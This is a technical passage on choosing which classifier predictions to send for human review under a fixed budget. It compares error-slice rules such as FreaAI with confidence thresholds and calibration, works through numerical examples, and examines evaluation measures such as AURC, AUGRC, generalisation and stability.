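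In practice, the method may do much better than this. Curtis and colleagues computed the best selection for some small instances of the mailing-list data, and the greedy result matched it for most budgets. They attribute this partly to the way the items overlapped. If wanted items overlap at least as much as unwanted ones, their method is guaranteed to reach about 32% of the best result. More than 99.8% of the pairs and triples of members they checked met this condition. Slices A and B meet it too, since the errors they cover are in an average of 1.65 of the two slices, and the correct predictions in 1.26. The four slices on which set cover failed don't meet it, because they share all their correct predictions and none of their errors. Ackerman and colleagues don't report which pattern is more common among FreaAI's slices.

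Curtis and colleagues also run the selection twice, once by ratio and once by the number of new wanted items, and keep the better result. This takes little extra work and would be worth copying. In the example with three slices, the second run takes A for its 20 errors and then C for its 9, which is the best pair. The second run doesn't help in the example with five slices, because the fifth slice also has the most errors.

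### Slices that add no correct predictions

The ratio is undefined when a slice would add errors but no correct predictions, because the denominator is zero. Such a slice should be added if it fits the review budget, since every extra review finds an error. But a program that treats the ratio as infinite ranks a slice that adds one error equally with a slice that adds ten. Ackerman and colleagues don't explain how their program handles this case.

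One solution is to divide the new errors by all the new cases instead, which gives the error rate among the newly flagged cases. This rate puts slices in the same order as the ratio. It equals 1 for any slice that adds only errors, and the number of new errors can break ties between such slices. A slice that adds no cases should be left out, because it makes the rule longer and may still flag extra cases in new data.

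A perfect score is also unreliable when it rests on very few cases. FreaAI's minimum size and significance test apply to the whole slice, but set cover scores only the cases that other slices haven't already flagged. If 38 of a slice's 40 cases are already flagged and the other two happen to be errors, the slice ranks at the top, even though two errors are weak evidence that new cases in the same region will also be wrong. Requiring each added slice to contribute a minimum number of unflagged cases would prevent this.

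### Choosing diverse subgroups instead

Subgroup discovery has its own methods for avoiding repetition, which Ackerman and colleagues describe as having a similar goal to set cover. In one version by van Leeuwen and Knobbe, each case has a weight of α^c, where c is the number of already chosen subgroups that contain it and α is at most 1. A case that is in none of them therefore has a weight of 1. At each step, they multiply each candidate subgroup's quality by the average weight of its cases and add the subgroup with the highest result, until they have the number of subgroups they want.

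One of their quality measures is proportional to the number of errors beyond what a random draw of the same size would contain. That number is 17 for A, 15.5 for B and 7.5 for C, so the method takes A first. With α = 0.5, the 30 cases that B shares with A each count half. This gives B an average weight of 0.7 and lowers its score from 15.5 to 10.9, which is still higher than C's, so the method picks A and B, the worst of the three pairs. With α = 0.1, B's score falls to 7.1, and the method picks A and C, the best pair.

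The outcome depends on α because the penalty applies to all shared cases, not just shared errors. B shares 60% of its cases with A but 83% of its errors. A filter based on Jaccard similarity, the number of shared cases divided by the number in either slice, has the same weakness. *What makes my queries slow?* (2021) uses this measure to thin out subgroups of slow database queries. The Jaccard similarity of A and B is 30/80, or 0.38, which looks like modest overlap. Counting only errors, it is 15/23, or 0.65.

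Diverse subgroups are meant to give an analyst an overview of the data, with no limit on how many cases they cover together. There is no single best overview. In *Discovering Skylines of Subgroup Sets* (2013), van Leeuwen and Ukkonen found that different balances between quality and diversity lead to clearly different sets. A review budget simplifies the choice, because a team can compare two rules by how many errors each catches in the same number of reviews.

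### Is the combined rule still readable?

Ackerman and colleagues favour slices largely because people can easily understand one such as "age 33 to 64 and 41 or more hours a week". But they concede that a union of all the slices probably won't be readable, and their three strategies limit the number of cases but not the number of slices. They don't report how many slices their final rules contain, and they didn't test whether people could understand the rules.

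By a rough calculation, the rules could be long. The build data for Adult has about 7,300 cases and 1,100 errors. If the minimum slice size is 5% of the number of errors, or 55 cases, a 10% budget of about 730 cases can hold 13 non-overlapping slices. If each slice has three conditions, the joined rule would have 39, and it could have more if the slices overlap.

A reviewer who asks why a case was flagged needs only one slice that contains it, so the explanation can be short even if the rule has 50 slices. To explain why a case was not flagged, the reviewer has to check all 50. A developer who wants to know where the model is weak has to understand the whole list, unless one or two slices contain most of the flagged cases.

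The error rates shown next to the slices can also mislead. With a budget of 20%, set cover would add A after B and C. A's own error rate is 0.33, but the 30 cases it adds contain only five errors, a rate of 0.17. These cases are the part of A outside B, so they have no short description of their own. A list for readers should show how many cases and errors each slice adds, as well as its overall error rate.

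The simplest remedy is to cap the number of slices. In the example, the best single slice is A, with 20 errors, and the best pair catches 29. A team can use its build data to count the extra errors a cap would miss and decide whether the shorter rule is worth it. *Discovering outstanding subgroup lists for numeric targets using MDL* (Proença, Grünwald and colleagues, 2020) builds this trade-off into the search by favouring the description that summarises the data most compactly. An extra subgroup or condition makes the description longer, so it is included only if it improves the summary enough to outweigh the added length.

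One of van Leeuwen and Knobbe's methods caps how often each feature may appear across the chosen subgroups, which spreads the rule over more features. This helps an analyst explore but gives a reviewer more to keep in mind. Ackerman and colleagues mention the opposite aim, using as few features as possible, but they offer no strategy for it.

A team could search only the features its reviewers know well. With four of the Adult dataset's 14 features, FreaAI would have 14 sets of one to three features to examine instead of 469. It would miss slices that depend on the excluded features, but the remaining features may provide substitutes for some of them. *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (2024) shows how to find such substitutes by searching for a different description whose cases match the original's as closely as possible.

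## Confidence thresholds, and when a slice catches errors they miss

A rule that combines slices takes much more work to build than a cut-off on the model's confidence. Unless reviewers need its descriptions, the rule is worth that work only if it catches errors the cut-off misses. Whether it can depends on how well the model's confidence ranks its predictions by how likely they are to be wrong.

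### Setting the cut-off

Ackerman and colleagues derive the threshold from the review budget. If N is the number of build cases and b is the budget, the threshold t is the largest confidence value in the build data for which

0 < (number of cases with a confidence of t or less) / N ≤ b.

The rule flags every case with a confidence of t or less. If every build case has a different confidence, the rule flags as many cases as the budget allows.

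Ties can leave part of the budget unused. Suppose there are 1,000 build cases and the budget is 10%, or 100 cases. Ninety cases have a confidence of 0.58 or less, and another 25 have exactly 0.59. Including those 25 would bring the total to 115, so t is 0.58 and the rule selects only 90 cases. It can't select just ten of the 25, because they all have the same confidence. If more than 100 cases shared the lowest confidence, no value of t would satisfy the condition, so there would be no rule.

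### Where a model's confidence comes from

In a random forest, each tree sends a case to one of its leaves and outputs the share of training cases in that leaf that have each label. The forest averages these shares over all its trees, predicts the label with the highest average, and uses that average as its confidence. Programs often grow the trees until each leaf contains only one label, in which case every tree outputs 0 or 1 and the confidence is the share of trees that agree with the prediction. With 100 such trees and two labels, confidence can take only 51 values, from 0.50 to 1.00. Adult has about 7,300 build cases, so an average of about 140 would share each value.

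A neural network computes a score for each label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The probability of label k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over all labels j,

where z_k is the logit of label k. With two labels and logits of 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.88. With logits of 4 and 0, it is 0.98.

Training usually keeps pushing the logits apart even after the network classifies its training cases correctly, so its confidence on new cases is often too high. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, dogs and cars. On 1,000 photographs outside the training set, the network's average confidence was 0.981, but its accuracy was 0.924.

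Some researchers replace the top probability with the margin, the difference between the two highest probabilities, or with the entropy, −Σ p_k ln p_k, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. With two labels, all three measures put the cases in the same order of confidence and so flag the same ones at any budget. If the top probability is p, the margin is 2p − 1 and the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). As p rises from 0.5 to 1, the margin rises steadily from 0 to 1 and the entropy falls steadily from 0.69 to 0.

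With three labels, rules based on margin, top probability and entropy can rank cases differently. One case might have probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27. A margin rule would flag the first case before the second because its top two probabilities are much closer, while a rule based on top probability or entropy would flag the second before the first. In practice the differences tend to be small. Across Gogulapati's ten classes, the rank correlation between top probability and entropy was 1.000 after rounding.

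### Worst labels and random draws

Ackerman and colleagues also use two weaker baselines. One, worst-label filtering, ranks the true labels by their error rate on the build cases. It then flags all cases with the worst label, then all cases with the next worst, and so on while the total stays within the budget.

This rule needs the true label of every new case, and anyone who has those labels can find the errors by comparing them with the predictions. Worst-label filtering is therefore useful only as a baseline for comparison. With two labels it usually can't serve even as a baseline, because the label with more errors tends to cover more cases than the budget allows. Ackerman and colleagues could fit such a rule on only one of their four datasets, Avila, where the 12 labels stand for the copyists of a medieval Bible. The other three have two labels each. The rule can work with two labels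 if the worse one is rare, as in fraud detection, but it would then flag every fraudulent payment, which is what the classifier is meant to find.

Gogulapati's test set has 10,000 photographs, 1,000 from each of ten classes. The network made 708 errors, including 163 on cats, its worst class. A 10% budget covers exactly the 1,000 cats, so worst-label filtering would catch 23% of the errors. The 1,000 photographs with the lowest confidence contain 425 errors, or 60%. A team could make the worst-label rule usable by replacing the true label with the predicted one, which would turn it into a kind of slice, such as "predicted to be a cat".

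The other baseline is a random sample that fills the budget. A strategy is useful only if it catches more errors than this sample.

### Why the order of the cases matters

Let r be the probability that the classifier is wrong about a case, given its features. The expected number of errors in a flagged set is the sum of r over its cases, so a team that can review k cases maximizes it by taking the k cases with the highest r. A single ordering, from the highest r to the lowest, therefore gives the highest expected error coverage however many cases the team can review.

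A confidence threshold takes cases in order of confidence, starting from the lowest. No rule can do better if cases with a higher r always have a lower confidence, even if the confidence values are inaccurate. Suppose that three applicants have error probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02, but the model's confidence is 0.85, 0.95 and 0.99, which implies error probabilities half as large. The model is overconfident, but a threshold would still flag the applicants in the right order. Muric and Minton assumed exact probabilities when they advised reviewing the cases closest to 0.5, but a team with a fixed budget needs only the right order.

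Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove that no score computed from a given set of features can have a higher AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) than the true error probability given those features. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen error ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen correct prediction. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a random one 0.5. The result also applies to a slice defined by those features, because a slice is a score with only two values, inside and outside.

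The error rate of a slice is a coarse estimate of r. Among the Adult cases, the classifier misclassified 25% of people aged 33 to 64 who worked 41 or more hours a week. A rule based on this slice flags all of them, including those for whom nearly every tree in the forest makes the same prediction. So a slice can be expected to catch more errors than a threshold that flags the same number of cases only if confidence puts some cases in the wrong order or can't separate them.

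This can happen even to a good model if the slice uses a feature the model lacks. For example, a lender might leave the branch office out of its credit model and later find that the model does badly on applicants from one branch. The model's confidence could be exactly right given the features it uses and still rank applicants in the wrong order once the branch is taken into account.

Ackerman and colleagues expect slices to hold up better than confidence thresholds on new data because slices directly target the relation between features and errors. Confidence also depends on the features, but training fits the model to the labels, while a slice search looks for the model's mistakes on cases not used in training. This is an advantage for slices, but the search has far less data to work with. In the Adult experiments, the classifier trained on about 34,000 cases, more than four times as many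 as the search had.

Gogulapati and others trace the ranking argument to C. K. Chow's 1970 reject rule, which applies when each review has a cost and the number of reviews is not capped. If an error costs 1 and a review costs d, the rule sends a case to review when its error probability r is greater than d. If a missed error costs a lender as much as eight reviews, d is 1/8, and the lender should review every case with an error probability above 0.125. If the model is calibrated, these are the cases with a confidence below 0.875.

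Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities because its cut-off is a fixed number. In the overconfident model example, a case with an error probability of 0.20 would have a confidence of 0.90 and would not be reviewed. A threshold set from a budget would rise with the model's confidence and flag the same cases as before.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier makes 70 errors on 1,000 build cases and reviewers can check 100. A simple condition on one feature splits the cases into two groups, A and B. The last column shows the number of errors the model's confidence implies, which is the sum of 1 − confidence over the cases.

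| | Cases | Confidence | Errors | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, less confident | 100 | 0.80 | 20 | 20 |
| Group A, more confident | 800 | 0.975 | 20 | 20 |
| Group B | 100 | 0.95 | 30 | 5 |

The threshold of 0.80 flags 100 cases, the less confident ones in group A, and catches 20 errors, an error coverage of 0.29. The slice "group B" also flags 100 cases but catches 30 errors, a coverage of 0.43. The slice catches more errors because the model is wrong about 30% of the cases in group B, although its confidence there implies an error rate of only 5%.

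If the model were calibrated in group B, the slice would contain only five errors. The threshold would still catch 20 errors, out of a new total of 45.

The slice catches more errors than the threshold only if group B contains more than 20. With 15, group B would have three times as many errors as its confidence implies and an error rate almost three times the overall average. FreaAI would very likely report it as a slice, since a random group would rarely have an error rate that high, but the threshold would still catch more errors. To catch more than the threshold, a slice needs a higher error rate than the least confident cases, which is usually much harder than exceeding the average.

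The slice's advantage also depends on how many cases reviewers can check. If they could check 200, the threshold would rise to 0.95 and include all of group B, for a total of 50 errors. The slice alone would still contain 30. A slice is most useful when reviewers can't check enough cases for the threshold to include those in the slice.

To make the same comparison on its own build data, a team can add up 1 − confidence over the cases in a slice and compare the sum with the number of errors there. It then does the same for the cases the threshold flags. If the sum matches the number of errors in both sets, the slice can't catch more errors than a threshold that flags equally many cases, because the threshold takes the cases with the largest values of 1 − confidence. In the example, confidence implies 15 more errors in the threshold's set than in the slice, but the slice has 25 more errors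 than its confidence implies, so it catches more.

### Why recalibration often doesn't help

Most methods for correcting a model's confidence to match its accuracy rescale the confidence values without changing their order, so a threshold with the same budget flags the same cases (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*).

Temperature scaling, the most common correction for neural networks, divides all the logits by the same positive number. With two labels, this doesn't change how cases rank by confidence, because confidence depends only on the difference between the logits, and every difference is divided by the same number. With more labels, some cases can change rank, but Kalita and Singh measured an average AUROC of 0.876 both with and without temperature scaling.

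Isotonic regression fits new confidence values to the observed accuracy but never reverses the order of two cases. In the worked example, accuracy is 0.80 at a confidence of 0.80 and 0.70 at a confidence of 0.95. Since isotonic regression can't put group B below the less confident cases in group A, it gives both sets a confidence of 0.75. The 200 cases are then tied for the lowest confidence, so no threshold matches a 10% budget.

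A correction that could reverse the order would solve the problem by lowering group B's confidence to 0.70, but only because no other cases have a confidence of 0.95. If the 800 more confident cases in group A also had a confidence of 0.95, there would be 900 cases at that level with 50 errors, an accuracy of 0.944. Anyone checking the model's calibration at each confidence level would find almost nothing wrong. The slice would still catch 30 errors, compared with 20 for the threshold, and no correction based on confidence alone could separate group B from the other cases at 0.95.

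Multicalibration is a stricter requirement than overall calibration because confidence must also be calibrated within many groups. Rabanser and Papernot describe a roughly equivalent practical test, in which a team trains a second model to predict the first model's errors and checks whether it ranks them better than confidence does. If it doesn't, slices on the same features probably add little. The comparison must use cases that neither model trained on, since the second model could otherwise memorise the errors.

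Even the best available order leaves many errors unflagged. Rabanser and Papernot compare real rules with a perfect one that would put every error ahead of every correct prediction. In the worked example, the perfect rule would catch all 70 errors with 100 flags, while the threshold leaves 50 among the 900 unflagged cases and the slice leaves 40. If nothing else distinguishes the cases within each group, a better order than the threshold's can catch only ten more errors. The other 40 remain because many cases with the same features have different outcomes, or because the classifier itself isn't good enough. A better classifier might avoid some of these 40 errors.

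Averaging several models can change the order of predictions when they are ranked by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot compared methods on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, using three types of network. Temperature scaling brought confidence closer to accuracy but left the gap to the perfect rule almost unchanged. Averaging the probabilities of five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most. A random forest already averages over its trees, so it may gain less from this.

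### How well confidence ranks real errors

Recent tests on images show that confidence is hard to beat for finding errors. Kalita and Singh tested whether a prediction that changes easily is more likely to be wrong. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as rotating it by two degrees, blurring it slightly or adding a little noise. They recorded how often the predicted label stayed the same and how much the confidence changed, and combined the two into a consistency score.

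In 48 runs with four networks and four image datasets, confidence had an average AUROC of 0.876 and consistency 0.819. Confidence did better in all 16 combinations of network and dataset, and consistency took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. The gap was only 0.016 for networks trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10, but consistency did better in just 3 of those 42 runs.

An alteration can change the predicted label only if the gap between the two highest logits is small compared with how far the alteration moves them. Confidence already reflects that gap. When Kalita and Singh compared images with similar gaps, the size of the movement predicted errors barely better than chance (AUROC 0.515).

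Confidence ranks errors less well among predictions that all have high confidence. In each run, about 600 images had a confidence of at least 0.90, and about 15 of these predictions were wrong. The difference between the top two logits ranked those errors with an AUROC of 0.773, compared with 0.692 for consistency. These figures are less certain than the overall ones because each run had only about 15 such errors.

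Gogulapati tested another addition, the distance between the 512 numbers the network uses to represent a photograph and their average for correctly classified photographs of the predicted class. A logistic regression combined this distance with top probability and entropy. The AUROC was 0.923 for confidence alone, 0.822 for distance alone and 0.881 for the combination, so adding the distance made the ranking worse.

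The error counts show how this affects a review team. Each cell gives how many of the 708 errors a method catches, with the error coverage in brackets.

| Share flagged | Confidence | Distance | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 425 (0.60) | 247 (0.35) | 422 (0.60) |
| 20% | 610 (0.86) | 439 (0.62) | 537 (0.76) |
| 30% | 665 (0.94) | 551 (0.78) | 597 (0.84) |
| 50% | 700 (0.99) | 660 (0.93) | 674 (0.95) |

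At a 10% budget, confidence and the combination are practically equal, even though their AUROCs differ by 0.042. The combination does worse than confidence only at larger budgets. AUROC summarises the whole ranking, including parts a small team will never review, so a team should compare rules at the budget it has.

Gogulapati trained only one network on one dataset, so the result might differ with another training run. The distance measure was also simple, and a better one might still help. But the result shows that extra information can make a ranking worse. Gogulapati suggests, but did not test, that random variation in the distance reshuffled the many photographs whose confidence was close to 1.

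### Errors made with high confidence

By definition, a threshold misses the errors that a model makes with high confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* describes geometrically how much information confidence leaves out. One of the networks in the study represents each image by 768 numbers, which confidence reduces to one. For any image, a small change to those numbers alters the confidence most in one direction and has almost no effect in the 767 directions at right angles to it. Two very different images can therefore have the same confidence, just as two loan applicants with a confidence of 0.93 can differ in age, income and working hours.

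The lost information may not help find errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* compares 20 methods on images that differ from the training data, including blurred photographs, drawings and photographs chosen because they are hard to classify. On the network with 768 features, confidence had an average AUROC of 0.854. The best method based only on the network's internal features reached 0.826, and some did no better than chance. These methods mostly measure how clearly an image belongs to one class and not another, which confidence already reflects.

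CANARY, the method that the study proposes, did improve on confidence by combining it with a measure of how unusual an image looks for its predicted class in the directions that vary least across the training images. On the study's main measure of ranking quality, CANARY did at least as well as confidence in 382 of 385 tests, but the average gains were small. On the three networks with detailed results, AUROC rose by 0.001, 0.005 and 0.009, with the largest gain on the network whose confidence ranked errors worst. CANARY also can't detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class.

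Confidence fails more seriously when something has distorted the model's output. Kalita and Singh altered images by amounts too small for most people to notice, to make networks misclassify them. Confidence then separated clean images from altered ones with an AUROC of 0.37, and a value below 0.5 means the altered images tended to have higher confidence. Consistency reached 0.83. It also ranked errors better than the difference between the top logits did on images with added noise, but not on images changed in other ways. Rabanser and Papernot likewise found that confidence fell further behind the perfect rule as they corrupted images more heavily.

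### Rare conditions in intensive care

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) report in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* that thresholds can do harm in medicine. They studied models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records and chest X-rays. For each condition, they set aside the predictions with the highest entropy, as if referring them to a doctor, and measured how well the model did on the rest.

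The model that did best before any corrections had an AUROC of 0.739 on all patients. On the patients who remained after a confidence threshold was applied, its AUROC averaged 0.705 across the possible cut-offs. If the threshold had been removing the hardest cases, the AUROC would probably have risen. Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the fall to poor calibration on rare conditions. The average calibration error was 2 percentage points over all patients but 49 points among those who had the condition.

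Both figures overstate the problem, because selecting patients by their true label makes almost any model of a rare condition look overconfident. Suppose that 5% of patients have a condition and the model gives every patient a probability of 5%. The model is perfectly calibrated. But for each patient who has the condition, it predicts "no" with a confidence of 0.95 and is wrong, so the calibration error in that group is 95 points.

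The fall in AUROC has a similar weakness. Here, AUROC measures how well the model separates patients with the condition from those without it, not how well it separates errors from correct predictions. When a condition is rare, most predicted probabilities are below 0.5, and the patients at greatest risk have the highest-entropy predictions. Referring these patients to a doctor leaves a group whose predicted risks are all low and close together. The AUROC in that group can fall even if the doctor now sees most of the patients the model got wrong.

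The corrections that Lechuga López and colleagues tried support the point about order. Temperature scaling slightly reduced the overall calibration error but left the AUROC after referral at 0.705. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised that AUROC to 0.764, even though the overall calibration error more than doubled, to 4.9 points. But the results varied widely between conditions, and few of the individual improvements were statistically significant.

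Patients with a rare condition that the model confidently misses resemble group B in the worked example, except that nobody can select them in advance, because the true label defines the group. A slice would help only if these patients also shared something visible in their records, such as an age range or a previous diagnosis.

### From images to tables

Most of this evidence comes from images. The ranking argument applies to any data, but the image studies don't measure how often confidence puts the rows of a table in the wrong order. They also didn't test slices. They compared confidence with distances and consistency scores, which give each image its own value, whereas a slice rule is meant to find a whole group in which the model is unusually overconfident. The poor results for distances are therefore weak evidence about whether such groups are common in credit or census data.

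Ackerman and colleagues compared slices with confidence thresholds on four tabular datasets, using random forests. On Adult, the slices caught more errors than the threshold did on the build data, but the difference was smaller on the evaluation data. These results are from 2023 or earlier and cover only one type of model, so a team using a different classifier should repeat the comparison on its own data.

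## Measuring errors caught, generalisation and stability

Which strategy catches more errors can depend on the review budget. In the example with groups A and B, the slice caught more errors than the threshold when reviewers could check 100 cases, but fewer when they could check 200. Ackerman and colleagues therefore fit each strategy at many budgets, and they repeat the experiment on ten random splits of each dataset. Each split uses 70% of the cases to train the classifier, 15% as build data and 15% as evaluation data. They measure how many errors the rules catch, how well the results carry over to new cases, and how much the results vary between splits.

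### Errors caught

Let b₁ to b_K be the budgets in increasing order. At budget b_i, the rule flags a share n_i of the cases and has an error coverage of m_i. Plotting m against n gives a staircase, because a rule grows by whole slices or by groups of cases with the same confidence. The measure is the area under the staircase, divided by the largest share flagged:

area = Σ m_i · (n_{i+1} − n_i) / n_K, summed over i = 1 to K − 1.

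The result is an average error coverage over all flagged shares from 0 to n_K. Coverage counts as zero for shares below n₁, so strategies score higher if they can produce a rule that flags only a small share.

Random flagging, the baseline, catches 1% of the errors by flagging 1% of the cases, 2% by flagging 2%, and so on. With budgets of 1% to 20% in steps of 1%, the coverages included in the sum run from 0.01 to 0.19 and add up to 1.90. Multiplying by the step of 0.01 and dividing by 0.20 gives an area of 0.095.

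The table shows an invented example with four budgets, in which each rule flags exactly the share that its budget allows.

| Budget | Slice rule, build | Slice rule, evaluation | Threshold, build | Threshold, evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 15% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Area | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

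Random flagging would score 0.075 here instead of 0.095, because wider steps leave out more of the area under the diagonal. Two areas are comparable only if they are computed at the same budgets.

The formula also wrongly ignores the error coverage at the largest share, because the sum stops at K − 1. The slice rule's area on the build data would still be 0.25 if it caught 90% of the errors at a budget of 20%. In the extreme case, a strategy finds one rule that flags 8% of the cases and catches 30% of the errors, and no further slice fits. The flagged share then stops growing, so every term in the sum is zero and the strategy scores 0, which is worse than random flagging.

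Joining the points with straight lines, starting from zero, would fix this. A point between two others on a line represents reviewing a random part of the newly flagged cases. The single rule would then score 0.15, compared with 0.04 for random flagging up to the same share. Random flagging up to 20% would score 0.10 whatever the steps.

Ackerman and colleagues plot error coverage instead of error rate because coverage is easier to compare between datasets on which the classifier makes more or fewer mistakes. The random baseline for coverage is the same whatever the classifier's error rate, but the highest possible area is not. On Adult, where the classifier gets 15% of cases wrong, a perfect rule would need a budget of 15% to flag every error, and its area over the 20 budgets would be 0.60. On Avila, where the classifier gets only 3% wrong, the area would be 0.90. An area of 0.30 is therefore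 41% of the way from random to perfect on Adult but only 25% on Avila.

### Risk-coverage curves and AUGRC

Research on abstaining classifiers uses the risk-coverage curve instead, and its usual summary is the area under that curve, AURC. One sorts the N cases from the most to the least confident, computes the error rate R_k among the first k cases for every k, and takes the average:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N.

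A lower AURC is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that AURC estimates the error rate to expect if the share of cases the model answers is picked at random. But a review team that can check at most 20% of cases needs the model to answer at least 80%, so about four-fifths of the values averaged in AURC are for shares the team would never use.

AURC also weights errors very unequally. With 1,000 cases, an error on the most confident one counts in all 1,000 averages, including R₁, which covers only that case, and adds 0.0075 to AURC. An error at rank 501 counts in only the last 500 averages, each over more than 500 cases, and adds 0.0007. Yet a team that reviews only the 100 least confident cases would miss both errors.

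*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the number of errors among the first k cases by N instead of k. It calls the average of these values the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). The error at rank 1 adds 0.001 to the AUGRC and the one at rank 501 adds 0.0005, so the first counts twice as much as the second instead of eleven times as much.

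Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, one method was more accurate than another and ranked its errors better, but its AURC was worse because it made a few errors with very high confidence. Those errors were on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC can penalise a method heavily for flaws in the data.

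AUGRC depends only on the classifier's accuracy and on how well confidence ranks its errors, as measured by AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · accuracy · (1 − accuracy) + ½ · (1 − accuracy)².

If we draw two cases at random, AUGRC is half the chance that either both are errors, or only one is an error and the model is more confident about it than about the correct one. Ranking cases by confidence gives an AUGRC of ½ · (1 − accuracy) if the ranking is random. If every correct case ranks above every error, AUGRC falls to ½ · (1 − accuracy)², which only a more accurate classifier can reduce.

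AUGRC is also closely related to the area that Ackerman and colleagues use. Let E be the classifier's overall error rate. If the flagged cases contain a share m of all errors (the error coverage), the remaining errors make up E · (1 − m) of all cases. Averaging over every flagged share from 0 to 1 gives AUGRC = E · (1 − A), where A is the area under the complete error-coverage curve. For a given classifier, AUGRC and A therefore rank all rules in the same order. A budget of 20% uses only the part of the curve up to a flagged share of 20%.

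Comparing two methods at the budget a team uses can give quite a different result from comparing them across all budgets. For Gogulapati's network, the AUGRC works out at 0.0076 for confidence and 0.0103 for confidence combined with a distance measure, which is over a third higher, but the two caught almost equally many errors at a budget of 10%.

Measures of the whole curve also put slices at a disadvantage, because a slice rule doesn't order the cases it leaves unflagged. AURC requires a complete order, and Gogulapati handles tied cases by using the expected risk under random ordering. In the example with groups A and B, the slice catches 30 of the 70 errors in its first 100 cases. If the other 900 cases follow in random order, its AUGRC is 0.0235. The threshold catches only 20 errors in its first 100 cases, but it also ranks the rest, and its AUGRC is 0.0175. The threshold therefore has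 the better (lower) score, even though the slice catches 50% more errors within the budget.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, describes a similar conflict. In one of its experiments, a method that did best when the model answered 50 to 70% of cases had a good area under the curve but was worse than its rivals at 80%. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where part of the range is irrelevant. With a fixed review budget, only one point in the range is relevant, so a team needs only the error coverage at that point.

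Other revisions of AURC adjust for the classifier's error rate. Excess AURC subtracts the AURC of a perfect order. Normalised AURC also divides by the difference between the AURCs of a random and a perfect order, so a perfect order scores 0 and a random one scores 1. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) uses the normalised version to evaluate how well scores rank a language model's calls to outside software by how likely they are to be wrong. A revised score beat the original on seven of ten data splits by normalised AURC and tied on two, but the differences in AUROC were small, and each score was ahead on some splits. The choice of measure can therefore decide which method appears better. Traub and colleagues object that normalising only rescales AURC for a given classifier, so confident errors keep their excessive weight.

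### Generalisation

Since some slices look bad on the build data only by chance, error coverage should fall on new cases. Ackerman and colleagues measure the size of the change. If m_i is the error coverage on the build data at budget b_i, and e_i is that coverage minus the coverage on the evaluation data, then

G = Σ e_i² / Σ m_i², summed over all K budgets.

Lower values of G are better. In the invented example, the slice rule's coverage falls by 0.08, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.14. Dividing the sum of the squared gaps, 0.0654, by the sum of the squared build coverages, 0.615, gives a G of 0.106. The threshold's coverage changes at only one budget, by 0.01, and its G is 0.0004. The square root of G is easier to interpret because it gives the typical gap as a fraction of build coverage, about 33% for the slice rule and 2% for the threshold.

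Measured by G, the slice rule is 250 times worse than the threshold, yet it catches more new errors at every budget. If the evaluation data contained 200 errors, the slice rule would find 72 of them at a budget of 20%, and the threshold would find 68. G measures how much performance changes, so a strategy that starts with much higher coverage can lose a lot of it and still catch more errors. A team that has evaluation data should compare the strategies' coverage on it directly.

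G is still useful for judging forecasts. A team that has only build data might expect the slice rule to catch half of the errors, but it would catch 36% of them on new cases. Staffing plans or loss estimates based on the build figure would therefore assume that the rule catches more errors than it does.

Squaring also removes the sign of the gap, so a rule that catches more errors on new cases than on the build data gets the same penalty as one that catches fewer. The formula also leaves out the flagged share. Suppose a rule flags 10% of the build cases and 15% of the evaluation cases, and catches 35% of the errors in both. Its gap is zero, although reviewers would have to read a 50% larger share of the evaluation cases for the same result. Ackerman and colleagues write that a stable strategy should flag similar shares of both datasets, but none of their three measures tests this directly,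 though the area on evaluation data does take the actual flagged share into account.

Small samples raise G even without overfitting. If a rule written before anyone saw the data catches 30% of errors in the long run, its coverage will still differ between two samples by chance. With M errors in each sample, the expected squared gap is about 2 · 0.30 · 0.70 / M. The Adult samples have about 1,100 errors each, so the typical gap is 2 percentage points and G is about 0.004. The Avila samples have only about 98 each, so the typical gap is 6.5 points and G is about 0.05. Averaging G over ten splits doesn't remove this effect, because squared gaps can't cancel out. A high G on a dataset with few errors is therefore weak evidence that a strategy overfits.

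### Stability

A strategy might find an excellent rule in one sample and a poor one in the next. To measure this, Ackerman and colleagues compare its build coverage across the ten splits. At a given budget, they use only the splits in which the budget lies between the smallest and the largest share that the strategy flags. Because a rule rarely fills its budget exactly, they read the coverage off each split's staircase at the budget itself. If q_i is the number of usable splits and v_i is the variance of the coverage across them, then

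V = (1/K′) · Σ v_i / √q_i,

where K′ is the number of budgets with at least one usable split. Lower values mean more stable results.

Ackerman and colleagues call V a weighted average, but the weights, 1/√q_i, don't add up to the divisor. If all ten splits are usable at every budget, V is the average variance divided by √10 (about 3.16). Running 40 splits instead of ten would then halve V without any change in the strategy.

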